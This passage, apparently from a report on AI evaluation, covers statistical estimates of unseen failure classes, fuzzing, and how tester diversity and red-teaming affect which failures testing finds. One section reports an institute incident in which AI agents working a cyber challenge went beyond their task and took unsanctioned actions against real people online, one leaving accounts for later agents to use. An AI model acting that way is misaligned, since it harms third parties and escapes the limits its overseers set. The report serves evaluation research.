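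Developers also hold some settings fixed through a whole test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes errors that shrink as a test grows, such as those from the choice of questions, from errors due to a fixed temperature, model or scoring method, which shrink only if researchers repeat the test under other settings. In Broadwater's study, GPT-OSS failed about 8% of the time at temperature 0 and about 3% at 0.8. A developer who tested only at 0.8 would have underestimated the rate at 0 by more than half, and more interactions at 0.8 would have made the estimate more precise without correcting it. The test itself can cause the same kind of error if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently.

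## How fast do new kinds of failure turn up as testing grows?

Testers who have caught a model inventing sources and claiming to have run code that it never ran will want to know how many other kinds of failure they haven't met. The detection formula gives the chance of seeing one failure class with a known rate. For many classes we can add those chances up. If class *i* has failure rate *p*ᵢ, the expected number of classes that turn up in *n* independent interactions is

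*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ],

where Σ means the sum over all classes. A graph of *S*(*n*) against *n* is called a discovery curve. Take a model with three failure classes, at rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million. On average, 1,000 interactions reveal 1.1 of them, 10,000 reveal 1.6 and 100,000 reveal 2.1. Testers can't draw this curve in advance, because they know neither the rates nor the number of classes. They only have a list of the failures that have turned up and how often each did.

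### Butterflies in Malaya

Ecologists have worked on the same problem for decades. In the early 1940s the naturalist Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 species twice, 44 species three times, and so on. Back in England, he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, give the answer in the form that Good and Toulmin worked out in 1956:

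118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75.

The alternating signs come from the Poisson distribution. Suppose Corbet could expect to catch λ butterflies of some species in two years. The chance that he misses it in the first two years and catches it in the next two is e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)). The bracket expands to λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …, and multiplying each term by e^(−λ) gives the chances of catching the species exactly once, exactly twice, exactly three times and so on. Adding this up over all species gives the expected number caught once, minus the expected number caught twice, plus the expected number caught three times, and so on.

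For a language model, each interaction corresponds to a butterfly and each failure class to a species. All good replies can count as one very common species.

### Estimating what a test has missed

The missing mass is the chance that the next interaction shows a failure class not yet seen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate it during their codebreaking work in the Second World War. Their estimate is

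*f*₁ / *n*,

where *f*₁ is the number of classes that turned up exactly once. To see why it works, imagine removing one interaction from the test and asking whether it shows a class that the others don't. The answer is yes only if it is the sole example of its class, and *f*₁ of the *n* interactions are. As Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain, the estimate is exactly right on average for a test one interaction shorter. For the full test it is therefore very slightly too high.

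Suppose a test of 10,000 interactions produces 60 bad replies, which reviewers sort into 15 classes. Six classes turned up once, three turned up twice and six turned up more often. The estimated missing mass is 6/10,000. If public users send the same mix of inputs, a service with 3 billion interactions a day would produce about 1.8 million daily replies that show a class of failure the testers never saw.

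This estimate is rough because it rests on six classes. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) gives its typical error, when failures are rare, as about √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*n*, where *f*₂ is the number of classes that turned up twice. That is about 3.5 in 10,000 here, so the missing mass could easily be half the estimate or one and a half times it. Lee and Böhme used a search algorithm to find better estimators for each sample, and these had about 80% of Good-Turing's mean squared error. Their typical error, the square root of that, was only about a tenth smaller.

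After a clean test, *f*₁ is zero, so the estimate is also zero. That zero is misleading, and a developer should instead use 3/*n*, from the rule of three.

The missing mass doesn't tell us how many classes are missing. For that, the ecologist Anne Chao proposed

*f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

If every class has the same expected count λ, then a share e^(−λ) of the classes never turns up, λe^(−λ) turn up once and λ²e^(−λ)/2 turn up twice. Squaring the number of classes seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice then gives exactly the number never seen. When the expected counts differ between classes, this formula underestimates on average, so statisticians treat it as a lower bound. For the invented test it gives 6²/(2 × 3) = 6, so there are probably at least six classes beyond the 15 on the list. If there are sixty, they are ten times as rare on average than if there are six, because their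 combined probability must equal the same missing mass.

### From rainforests to image files

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought these estimators into software testing, specifically fuzzing, in which one program feeds huge numbers of random inputs to another and checks for crashes. He treated each input as an individual animal and its path through the code as the animal's species.

In his main example, he ran a popular fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. The first day went as follows.

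| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths that came up once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths that came up twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in 1 million | 8 in 10 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 78% | 98% |

Another six days of fuzzing raised the share by less than two percentage points, so a researcher could reasonably have stopped after the first day. AFL's display shows only the time since the last new path, which is a poor guide to how long the next one will take. After 24 hours, the display showed 31 seconds, but the expected wait was 15 minutes. A developer who stops testing a language model because no new kind of failure has appeared for a few days is relying on the same kind of measure.

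Chao's formula also overestimated the total from the 12-hour figures, putting it at about 6,370 paths. After a week and 973 million inputs, AFL had found 5,392, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The formula gives a lower bound on average when inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution, but AFL modifies the inputs that reached new paths and tries them again, which is probably why the estimate was too high. Red-teamers work in a similar way, so estimates from their lists of failures can be misleading too. Despite this bias, Böhme found that the estimators' errors were reasonably small and shrank as the number of inputs grew, in tests on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing.

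The fuzzer, AFL, found no crashes. Böhme uses the missing mass, the chance that the next input takes an undiscovered path, as an upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash, since any undiscovered crash must lie on such a path. This bound is valid but loose. The rule of three, applied to 124.8 million inputs without a crash, gives a bound of about 2.4 in 100 million, which is roughly thirty times lower. Both calculations treat AFL's inputs as independent. When a test finds no failures, counting species therefore doesn't improve the bound on the failure rate, but it does show whether another day of the same testing would find anything new.

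### How far ahead the estimates reach

To predict what a further test *t* times as large as the first will find, Good and Toulmin multiply the number of species caught *i* times by *t*ⁱ. This works well when *t* is at most 1, so that the total sample no more than doubles. For larger *t*, the later terms dominate the prediction. If Corbet had planned four more years of trapping instead of two, the fifteen columns of his table would have given a prediction of 8,388 new species, although they contain only 435. Leaving out the last column, which holds six species, changes the prediction to minus 188,220.

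Orlitsky and colleagues cut the series off at a random point and average over the possible cut-offs, so that most of the errors cancel. They prove that this gives usable predictions up to a value of *t* proportional to the logarithm of *n*, and that no method can do better for every possible distribution. The natural logarithm of 1 million is about 14, so a test of a million interactions might support a prediction for ten times as many. One day of ChatGPT, at 3 billion interactions, is 3,000 times as many. Their guarantee also measures the error against the number of new interactions, which is far larger than any plausible number of failure classes, so even within that range it is little help in predicting whether ten or thirty new classes will turn up.

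A short-range forecast can also fail if the inputs change. Eight of Böhme's eleven forecasts were within one percentage point. But ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, his method forecast that the fuzzer, AFL, would have executed 71.7% of the program's code by the fifteenth minute. It had executed 83.3%, because it had reached a new part of the program. A language model's users could cause a similar jump when the developer gives the model a new tool.

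The missing mass is the chance that a public interaction shows a class of failure absent from the test. If the mix of inputs doesn't change, this chance is the same on the first day as on the hundredth, so we can multiply it by any number of interactions to forecast how often users will meet such failures, but not how many different kinds they will meet.

### A model with a long tail of rare failures

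The benefit of further testing depends on how failure rates vary across classes. If every class occurred about once in 1,000 interactions, a test of 10,000 interactions would find almost all of them. Suppose instead that a model has ten failure classes with rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, ten between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and so on down to 1 in 1 billion, for a total of 60 classes in six bands. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because the rare classes together still matter. The number ten is invented, but the pattern resembles one that researchers have measured in software.

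This model fails in about 1 of every 230 interactions. A test of *n* interactions finds nearly all the kinds of failure that are much more common than 1 in *n* and almost none that are much rarer. A test ten times as large finds about ten more kinds, because it can detect failures one-tenth as common.

| Test interactions | Classes found, on average | Classes not found | Missing mass | Public interactions a day that show a class absent from the test, at 3 billion |
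|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12.5 | 47.5 | 1 in 2,300 | 1.3 million |
| 100,000 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 1 in 23,000 | 130,000 |
| 1 million | 32.5 | 27.5 | 1 in 230,000 | 13,000 |
| 10 million | 42.5 | 17.5 | 1 in 2.3 million | 1,300 |
| 100 million | 52.1 | 7.9 | 1 in 25 million | 120 |
| 1 billion | 59.0 | 1.0 | 1 in 630 million | 5 |

Until the test is large enough to reach the rarest classes, the missing mass is almost exactly 4.3/*n*. The constant comes from a result in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield's 1996 paper on software faults. If each tenfold band of rates contains 2.3*k* faults, and programmers repair each fault when it first appears, the failure rate after *t* tests is *k*/*t*. With ten classes per band, *k* is 10/2.3, or about 4.3.

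After a million tests, 3 billion daily interactions would still produce about 13,000 failures from classes that the tests had not found. About 90% of these would come from the eight or so unseen classes more common than 1 in 10 million, and the other twenty or so classes would cause only about 1,300 a day in total. The next million tests are therefore worth running if the aim is to spare users most of these failures, but they would find almost none of the rarest classes.

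Recognition matters as much here as it did for a single failure. If reviewers notice a class of failure only after it has turned up ten times, the chance that an interaction shows an unnoticed class is ten times as high, or 43/*n*. After a million tests, the public would encounter unnoticed classes about 130,000 times a day.

In this model, a test of any size between 10,000 and 10 million interactions is expected to find about 4.3 classes exactly once and about 2.2 exactly twice. Good and Turing's estimate of the missing mass, which is the number of classes seen once divided by *n*, is right on average but has a typical error of about two thirds. Chao's formula gives about four unseen classes at every test size in that range, although a million interactions leave 27 or 28 unseen. It is a correct lower bound, but anyone who took it as an estimate would think the list of failures was nearly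 complete.

The number of classes seen only once can also reveal a heavy tail. On libjpeg-turbo, this count fell from 447 to 95 as the number of inputs doubled, a sign that the fuzzer was running out of new paths. In the model with 60 classes, it stays near four however large the test gets. A developer could record the count at 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million interactions to see which pattern a language model follows, but with counts this small, random variation would hide all but a large change.

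#### The worst case

Bishop and Bloomfield also derived a bound on the failure rate after testing that depends only on the number of faults and the number of tests. A fault with rate *p* goes unseen through *t* tests with probability e^(−*pt*), so on average it contributes *p*e^(−*pt*) to the later failure rate. Common faults contribute little because testers have almost certainly found them, and very rare ones contribute little because they seldom occur. The contribution is largest when *p* is 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(e*t*), with e ≈ 2.72. With *N* faults, the average failure rate after testing is therefore at most *N*/(e*t*).

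With 60 classes and a million interactions, the bound is about 1 in 45,000, five times the missing mass in the table. It would be exact if all 60 classes had a rate of 1 in 1 million. With ten unknown classes, the most that OpenAI's researchers allowed for in their GPT-5.4 prediction, the bound is 3.7/*n*. Bishop and Bloomfield compared their bound with test records from an experiment on three versions of the same program, with 31 faults in total, and found that the times between failures were mostly longer than the bound required. Using the bound requires an estimate of *N*. Software engineers can estimate it from the length of the code and the number of faults in similar programs, but there is no obvious equivalent for a language model.

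### What software testing has found

Evidence from ordinary software supports the assumption of equal numbers in every band. In 1984, Edward Adams published an analysis of the faults that customers had met in IBM's products. According to *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, a 1999 Cambridge technical report by Brady, Anderson and Ball, he found nearly the same spread of fault rates, over several orders of magnitude, in many different products. Each tenfold band held about the same number of faults among the rarer ones, but about three times as many as the band above it among the more common ones.

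Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults before customers meet them comes from a fairly small number of common faults, which turn up early. Likewise, in the invented model, fixing the 12 or 13 classes that a test of 10,000 interactions finds would remove about 90% of all failures, although 47 or 48 of the 60 classes would remain.

The chance that any single bug survives testing falls exponentially with the number of tests, *t*. In large systems, however, the chance that the next test fails falls only as *k*/*t*, as Adams first measured. Brady and colleagues attribute this slower fall to testing removing the common bugs first, then progressively rarer ones. They prove that the failure rate can't exceed *k*/*t*, where *k* is smaller than the initial number of bugs, and argue that large systems stay close to this limit over a wide range of *t*. The result assumes that programmers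 fix every bug that a test reveals, without adding new ones. When the failure rate follows *k*/*t*, halving it requires doubling the total number of tests.

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time in total and counted crashes, known vulnerabilities and several kinds of code coverage. The number of additional discoveries rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines, so each further discovery required multiplying the computing power by a roughly constant factor. Adding machines was more effective at speeding up discoveries that one machine could already make. The vulnerabilities that one machine exposed in 5 hours 40 minutes took 512 machines less than a minute.

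They simulated 512 machines by dividing the times recorded in their runs, so six hours on one machine counted as 45 minutes on eight. This ignores the overhead of coordinating machines, so real runs would take longer.

The straight line comes from adding up many S-shaped curves. On a logarithmic scale of testing effort, the chance of finding one particular vulnerability stays near zero, climbs over about two tenfold steps and levels off near 100%. If the vulnerabilities are spread evenly over the scale, a new one starts its climb as another finishes, and the total rises steadily. Some programs did worse than the line. For Wireshark, which inspects network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code than eight. In libxml2, which reads XML files, discoveries suddenly sped up during a three-month run and then followed a new line that nobody could have predicted from the earlier part of the run.

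These results apply to language models only by analogy. A programmer can usually remove a bug by changing a few lines, while retraining a model may make a class of failure less common without removing it. The laws also describe testing done the same way throughout, and changing who tests can produce a different curve. Still, growth is slow whenever there are many kinds of failure with widely different rates, which seems likely for a system that answers questions on almost any subject.

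### What counts as one kind of failure

All of these estimates depend on how reviewers sort the failures, and reasonable reviewers will sort them differently. A model that invents a court case, a journal article and a quotation has either one failure class, "inventing a source", or three. In the hypothetical test with 60 bad replies, a reviewer who treats every bad reply as its own class gets *f*₁ = 60 and a missing mass of 0.6%, which is the total failure rate, and would conclude that the test has hardly begun. A reviewer who puts all 60 into a single class gets *f*₁ = 0 and a missing mass of zero, and would conclude that the test is complete.

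Software testers face a milder version of this problem because a machine sorts their inputs. Even so, each "path" that AFL counts is a group of paths that run through the same parts of the code a similar number of times. Böhme and Falk counted two kinds of code coverage in the same runs and got lines with different slopes, because one measure splits the code more finely than the other. Both lines were nearly straight, so discovery slowed down under both definitions, though the counts differed.

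Brady and colleagues note that their law holds for any type of bug, such as life-threatening ones, if the definition is consistent and enough bugs fall within it. For a language model, that means setting the rules for sorting failures before the test and using the same rules for every model in a comparison. The rules should also reflect what the developer would do about a failure. If one change to the training would stop the model inventing both court cases and journal articles, a single class is enough. If each needs its own fix, a developer who merges them may repair one and believe that both are gone.

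The missing mass also doesn't account for severity. The 13,000 daily encounters in the example could all be odd phrasings, or a few could be dangerous medical advice. A developer can run the calculation on severe failures alone, but a test usually finds so few of them that *f*₁ is zero or one, too low for a useful estimate.

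## Does more volume or more diversity find more failures?

Testers who keep working in the same way find new kinds of failure more and more slowly, as the discovery curve shows. A developer who can collect another 100,000 interactions has to decide whether to sample the same way or to add people, languages and tasks that the test has barely covered.

The argument for volume is that nobody can predict everything people will do with a chatbot. A hand-picked group of testers leaves out whatever the person who picked them didn't think of, while public traffic includes whatever users actually do. Volume also requires no theory about where the faults are, because enough traffic will contain any failure that happens to users. When a failure occurs at a fixed low rate, only more interactions help. The limit Kaur found on what an affordable test can show about very rare failures applies to any such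 test, "whatever its prompt diversity".

The argument for diversity is that a failure often depends on a particular kind of input, and other inputs will hardly ever trigger it, however many there are. By 2018, Google's automated testing service OSS-Fuzz was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 open-source projects, over 3,000 times the number of messages ChatGPT received daily in the summer of 2025. Böhme points out that testing stopped making progress on some of these programs after a few hours, but continued to make progress on others for days. Once testing had stalled, another trillion similar inputs would have been almost useless, while a few inputs of a kind the service never generated might have revealed new failures.

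### Two failures and two kinds of tester

Suppose type A testers write in English about software and type B testers write in Portuguese about family law. In failure X, the model invents a software function. This happens in 1 of every 1,000 interactions with type A and 1 of every 100,000 with type B. In failure Y, the model invents a court ruling, and the rates are reversed. The developer can run 3,000 interactions.

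| Interactions from A / from B | Chance of finding X | Chance of finding Y | Failures found, on average | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 / 0 | 95% | 3% | 0.98 | 3% |
| 2,700 / 300 | 93% | 28% | 1.21 | 26% |
| 2,250 / 750 | 90% | 54% | 1.43 | 48% |
| 1,500 / 1,500 | 78% | 78% | 1.56 | 61% |

Type A testers alone find 0.98 of the two failures on average, and an even split finds 1.56. To match the even split, type A testers would need about 82,000 interactions, 27 times as many. They are nearly certain to find X within the first few thousand and would spend the rest looking for Y, which they trigger once in 100,000 tries. Moving 300 interactions to type B raises the chance of finding Y from 3% to 28% and lowers the chance of finding X by two percentage points.

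In every row, the test contains about three bad replies on average and has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Diversity changes only how many different failures those replies represent. A developer who just wants to know whether the model ever invents things can use the cheapest testers, but one who wants a list of what to fix should use both types.

However, the even split lowers the chance of finding X from 95% to 78%. If X were a dangerous drug dose and Y a clumsy phrase, the developer would do better to use only type A interactions. For a 95% chance of finding each failure, the developer needs about 5,900 interactions split evenly, or 300,000 from type A alone.

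Suppose a failure Z occurs once in a million interactions with every type of user. The 3,000 interactions have a 0.3% chance of finding it however the developer divides them, and a 95% chance takes 3 million. Recruiting more diverse testers wouldn't change either number. Kaur's proof applies to failures like Z because it assumes a fixed failure rate and calculates how many trials are enough. The rate of Y depends on who tests the model. It is 1 in 100,000 when only type A does and about 1 in 2,000 when the two types share the work, so choosing different inputs can make a failure common enough to find.

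The developer doesn't know beforehand whether the undiscovered failures resemble Y or Z. The developer should spend the money on new kinds of tester if most are like Y, and on cheap automated interactions if most are like Z.

### Why two different methods miss less than one method used twice

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that mixing methods also has an advantage when looking for faults in programs. They assume that some faults are harder to find than others, and that a fault that is hard for one method may be easy for another.

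Let θ_A(*i*) be the chance that method A misses fault *i*. If a team applies A twice, with fresh test cases each time, it misses that fault with probability θ_A(*i*)². Averaged over all the faults, this gives

average of θ_A² = (average of θ_A)² + variance of θ_A.

The variance is never negative, so a second round with the same method always does as badly as independence would predict or worse. The faults that survive the first round are mostly the ones that this method is bad at finding. If the team uses A once and a different method B once, the average chance of a miss is

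average of θ_A × θ_B = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is negative when the faults that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. A mix can then do better than two independent rounds.

In the example with X and Y, one round could be 1,500 interactions from one type of tester. A round from type A misses X 22% of the time and Y 98.5% of the time, or 60% on average. If two rounds were independent, both would miss 36% of the time. Two rounds from type A actually both miss 51% of the time, because the second is as unlikely to find Y as the first. With one round from each type, both miss 22% of the time.

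Littlewood and colleagues also proved that if using one method twice works as well as using another twice, then using each once works better, unless every fault is exactly as hard to find with one method as with the other. With more than two methods and no reason to prefer any of them, a team should spread its effort as evenly as it can. For example, dividing five rounds among three methods as 2, 2 and 1 is better than dividing them as 3, 1 and 1.

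They illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists had trained computer science students either to read the code for mistakes or to run the program and check its behaviour. The results cover 27 code readers and 36 testers, who worked on two programs with eight planted faults each. The faults were based on real ones the researchers had seen at signalling contractors. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers, while another was missed by 78% of the readers but only 19% of the testers. Littlewood and colleagues used these figures to calculate what two rounds of work would miss.

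| Two rounds of work | Faults missed, program 1 | Program 2 | Both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |

One tester combined with one reader did best on both programs, although testers did worse than readers on their own. The combination did best even on program 1, where the covariance was slightly positive.

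Mixing methods isn't always better than repeating one, though. Readers were much better at finding one group of the planted faults, and testers were much better at finding the other, which made up only a quarter of the total. If it had made up half, the same kind of calculation shows that two testers would have missed 19.2% of the faults, and one tester and one reader 19.4%. When one method suits the faults better, a second round of it can be as good as a round of a different method. The experiment was also small, with sixteen planted faults, and used students instead of engineers.

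For a language model, the methods could be replayed conversations, machine-written prompts and human attackers. The even-spread rule holds only if the developer can define units of effort that are about equally effective across methods, such as 10,000 replays and one day of an expert's time. Littlewood and colleagues suggest adjusting the amounts until the methods are equally effective, but this requires a record of which faults, such as planted ones, each method has found and missed.

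### Testing as users behave, or where faults are likely

Software engineers have argued for decades over a related choice. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs with the same frequencies as in real use and waits for failures, as when replaying a random sample of past conversations with a chatbot. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls the alternative debug testing, in which the tester picks inputs that seem likely to break the program, as in red-teaming.

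A development method called Cleanroom generally left out debug testing, and one critic wrote that it led to false confidence. Frankl and colleagues report that experienced developers of flight-control software found the idea of giving up debug testing profoundly disturbing. The researchers suspected that much of the debate rested on strong beliefs with little evidence, so they built a simple model to compare the two approaches.

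Their measure is the failure rate that users experience after the developer has fixed every failure the test found. This is better than measuring the chance of finding a failure, since a tester can find plenty of failures that hardly any users would ever meet. In one of their examples, a program has one common failure, which occurs on 1 input in 1,000, and 19 rarer ones, each on 1 input in 10,000. The debug testers divide the possible inputs into 20 areas, one for each failure, and send the same number of tests to each. Each test in the common failure's area has a 5% chance of triggering it, but the tests are nearly useless for finding the other failures.

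| Tests run | Remaining failures per 10,000 uses, operational testing | Remaining failures per 10,000 uses, debug testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 29 |
| 400 | 25.0 | 22.6 |
| 1,318 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 19.0 |

After 400 tests, debug testing is ahead because it has probably removed the common failure. Operational testing catches up at about 1,318 tests. By 10,000 tests, it has removed about 12 of the 19 rarer failures, while debug testing has probably removed none of them. Frankl and colleagues admit that they had to adjust the numbers carefully to give debug testing its small early lead. Still, the example shows that which method is better can change during testing, and a tester who doesn't know which failures remain can't tell when that happens.

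Another example shows that testers who find failures more often can still be less likely to reach a target failure rate. A program has one failure that occurs on 1 input in 100 and five that each occur on 1 input in 1,000. The developer wants to reduce the total failure rate from 1.5% to 1%, which requires fixing either the common failure or all five rare ones. Debug testers run six tests, one aimed at each failure. Each test for a rare failure has a 50% chance of triggering it, while the test for the common failure has a 1% chance. They find at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for six operational tests, but they reach the target only 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for operational testing. A red team that finds failures almost every day may therefore be doing little to reduce the failures ordinary users encounter.

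For a single failure, debug testing is better than operational testing if it has a higher chance of triggering the failure per test, multiplied by the number of tests the budget allows. If an expert's message costs 50 times as much as an automated replay, the expert has to trigger the failure more than 50 times as often per message. Targeted testing easily meets this condition for the weapon requests in the earlier example, but not for a failure that any request can trigger.

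Frankl and colleagues also studied how a tester should divide a fixed total chance of triggering a failure on each test among the possible failures. With only one test, the tester should put all of it on the most frequent failure. As the number of tests grows, the tester should spread it over rarer and rarer failures, and in the limit give every failure an equal share.

The main gap in this model is that it ignores severity. It measures a failure's importance only by how often it occurs, as Frankl and colleagues acknowledge. By that measure, a language model that gives out weapon instructions once in 3 billion messages has a negligible fault. Frankl and colleagues suggest making the same comparison separately for each level of severity. For the most severe failures, which are mostly too rare to show up in any feasible sample of ordinary traffic, that comparison favours debug testing.

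But a developer can't use debug testing to estimate how safe the model has become, because the failure rate on inputs chosen to break the model doesn't carry over to ordinary use. Frankl and colleagues also mention preliminary results suggesting that even debug testers who do better on average than operational testers would vary more from program to program, and so would more often leave a program with an unacceptably high failure rate. Operational testing removes failures in proportion to how often they occur and gives an estimate of the remaining failure rate.

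A developer can use both targeted and operational testing, and the order matters. In the 20-failure example, the best plan is to send a few hundred targeted tests, fix the common failure and then switch to operational testing. Frankl and colleagues describe more complicated cases in which debug testing is better at first, then operational testing, then debug testing again.

### Bug bounties: more people or different people?

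The programmer Eric Raymond wrote of open-source software that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". That could be because of the number of eyeballs or because they belong to different people. Bug bounty programmes, in which a company pays outsiders for each security flaw they report, offer some evidence on which explanation is right. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) analysed the rewards paid by 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that hosts them.

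The number of paid finds grew in proportion to the number of participating researchers raised to the power 1.10. Doubling the researchers went with about 2.1 times as many finds, and ten times the researchers with about 12.6 times as many. This looks very different from automated testing, where Böhme and Falk had to multiply computing power by a constant factor for each additional discovery.

Individual researchers, however, soon stopped finding flaws in any one programme. According to Maillart and colleagues' fitted curve, a researcher's tenth find in the same programme was only about 1.4% as common as a first. Across all programmes, a tenth find was about 9% as common as a first. The same people with the same skills kept finding flaws when they moved to another company's software.

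Maillart and colleagues interpret this as support for an idea from Brady and colleagues' work on software faults, that each tester's skills and habits expose a particular set of faults. Once a tester has found those, more hours from the same person add little, while a newcomer can find different ones. They therefore advise companies to focus on recruiting researchers who haven't yet taken part, rather than on keeping those who did well. They criticise Uber, which designed its programme partly to select a small group of experts to hire, because this treats researchers as interchangeable and may discourage everyone who doesn't expect a job.

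A developer of language models faces the same choice when it renews its red-team contracts. On this evidence, it should spend at least part of the budget on new attackers rather than rehire only last year's most successful ones, especially if the model hasn't changed much.

A programme with more researchers also gets more hours of work, so the growth in finds could come from the extra hours as much as from differences between researchers. Maillart and colleagues had no data on how long anyone spent searching. Researchers also choose which programmes to join and may be drawn to software with many flaws. That would link the number of researchers to the number of finds even if newcomers had no special advantage.

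The decline in each person's finds is better evidence for diversity, because it compares researchers with themselves over time. But people may stop because they lose interest rather than because they run out of ideas. In the simplest statistical model that Maillart and colleagues fitted, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to every existing one. Some researchers evidently left old programmes for easier money at new ones while there were still flaws to find.

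The programmes' total rate of finds also fell more slowly than the work on software testing would suggest. It declined roughly in proportion to time raised to the power −0.4, so the tenth week after launch produced about 40% as many finds as the first. Testing one piece of software in one way for ten times as long would be expected to cut the rate to about 10% of its starting level. New researchers arriving over time may explain part of the difference, but Maillart and colleagues think the way people schedule their work may explain it too. Some programmes did not follow this pattern. Twitter's received reports at an almost constant rate, and reports to VKontakte's peaked months after launch.

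### Ten of 122 agent runs

A small test can find something that nobody has seen before if it puts a model in an unusual setting. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a July 2026 case in which the institute gave AI agents a hard cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond its task and took actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence of real-world harm.

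| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. Some task instructions were also misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. No number of runs without internet access could have shown these actions. A million ordinary conversations wouldn't have shown them either, because they don't involve an agent that has the tools to reach strangers and works for hours on a nearly impossible problem.

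But the setting alone wasn't enough, since five models in the same exercise never showed the behaviour in 44 runs. If AISI had tested only those five, it might well have concluded that open internet access was safe. With Mythos 5 in that setting, about 13 independent runs would have been enough for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, given the observed rate.

The ten events in the table were clustered, not independent. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. It left behind accounts and instructions that agents in later runs found and used. The effective sample size is therefore well below 122, and the 21% is a rough figure even for this setting. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

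The institute's graders didn't find the behaviour either. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems, and a review of all the runs then uncovered the rest. Existing grading instructions are less likely to cover what happens in stranger settings.

### A billion users bring both

Public use finds failures that testers miss, but it is hard to tell whether this is because of volume or diversity. A service with a billion users has more kinds of people as well as more messages.

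In the example of failures X and Y, suppose that 99% of public messages come from type A users and 1% from type B. Failure Y then occurs about once in 50,000 public messages. A random sample of public traffic needs about 150,000 interactions for a 95% chance of including at least one case, about 25 times as many as a sample split evenly between the two types. At 3 billion interactions a day, though, public traffic produces about 60,000 cases of Y daily despite the uneven mix. About half of them happen to the 1% of users who are type B.

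An even split is possible only if the developer knows that type B exists. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of user, who all send equally many messages. Each kind has its own failure, which occurs in 1 of every 1,000 of its interactions and never in anyone else's. A developer who has thought of one kind, or of 100, can recruit only those, while public traffic includes all 1,000.

| Interactions | Failures found with one kind of user | With 100 kinds | With all 1,000 kinds |
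|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 26 | 30 |
| 300,000 | 1 | 95 | 259 |
| 3 million | 1 | 100 | 950 |

At 3,000 interactions, testing with 100 kinds of user finds as many failures as testing with 1,000. A test that small rarely finds the same failure twice, so more variety doesn't help. At 3 million, the 100 kinds produce no new failures, and almost all the remaining ones come from the public's other 900 kinds. With only one kind of user, increasing the volume a thousandfold, from the top row to the bottom, finds almost no additional failures.

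In this model, volume and diversity multiply each other. A developer with a small budget gains a lot from a moderately varied group of testers and little from trying to reach every kind of user. Someone who can already run millions of automated interactions gains mostly from finding kinds of input that the automation doesn't yet produce. The equal shares are unrealistic, since real groups of users differ enormously in size. Some failures also affect everyone, and the higher the proportion of these, the closer the columns come to one another.

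Public traffic also varies much less in what the model has permission to do than in subject and language. A billion people use a chatbot with the tools and filters that the developer has released, so even their combined messages contain nothing from a setting such as AISI's. Most of them aren't trying to break it.

A developer could use its existing conversations to measure how much of the benefit comes from having different users. It would compare 100,000 interactions from 100,000 users with 100,000 interactions from 1,000 users (100 each), counting the kinds of failure in both samples under the same grading rules. If the counts were about equal, most of the benefit would come from the number of interactions, but if the sample with more users contained many more kinds of failure, most of it would come from the variety of users. The comparison would apply only to failures more common than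 about 1 in 33,000 interactions, because samples of this size will often miss rarer ones.

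## Can a small test forecast failures at a much larger scale?

By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 interactions with no failures can only show that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. Testers would learn more from each input's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model fails each time it answers that input. Two inputs can both get a good answer in a test even if one would get a bad answer once in 100 tries and the other once in 10 billion. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, measure these probabilities on a small set of inputs. They then extrapolate from the highest ones to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

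### Measuring a chance too small to see

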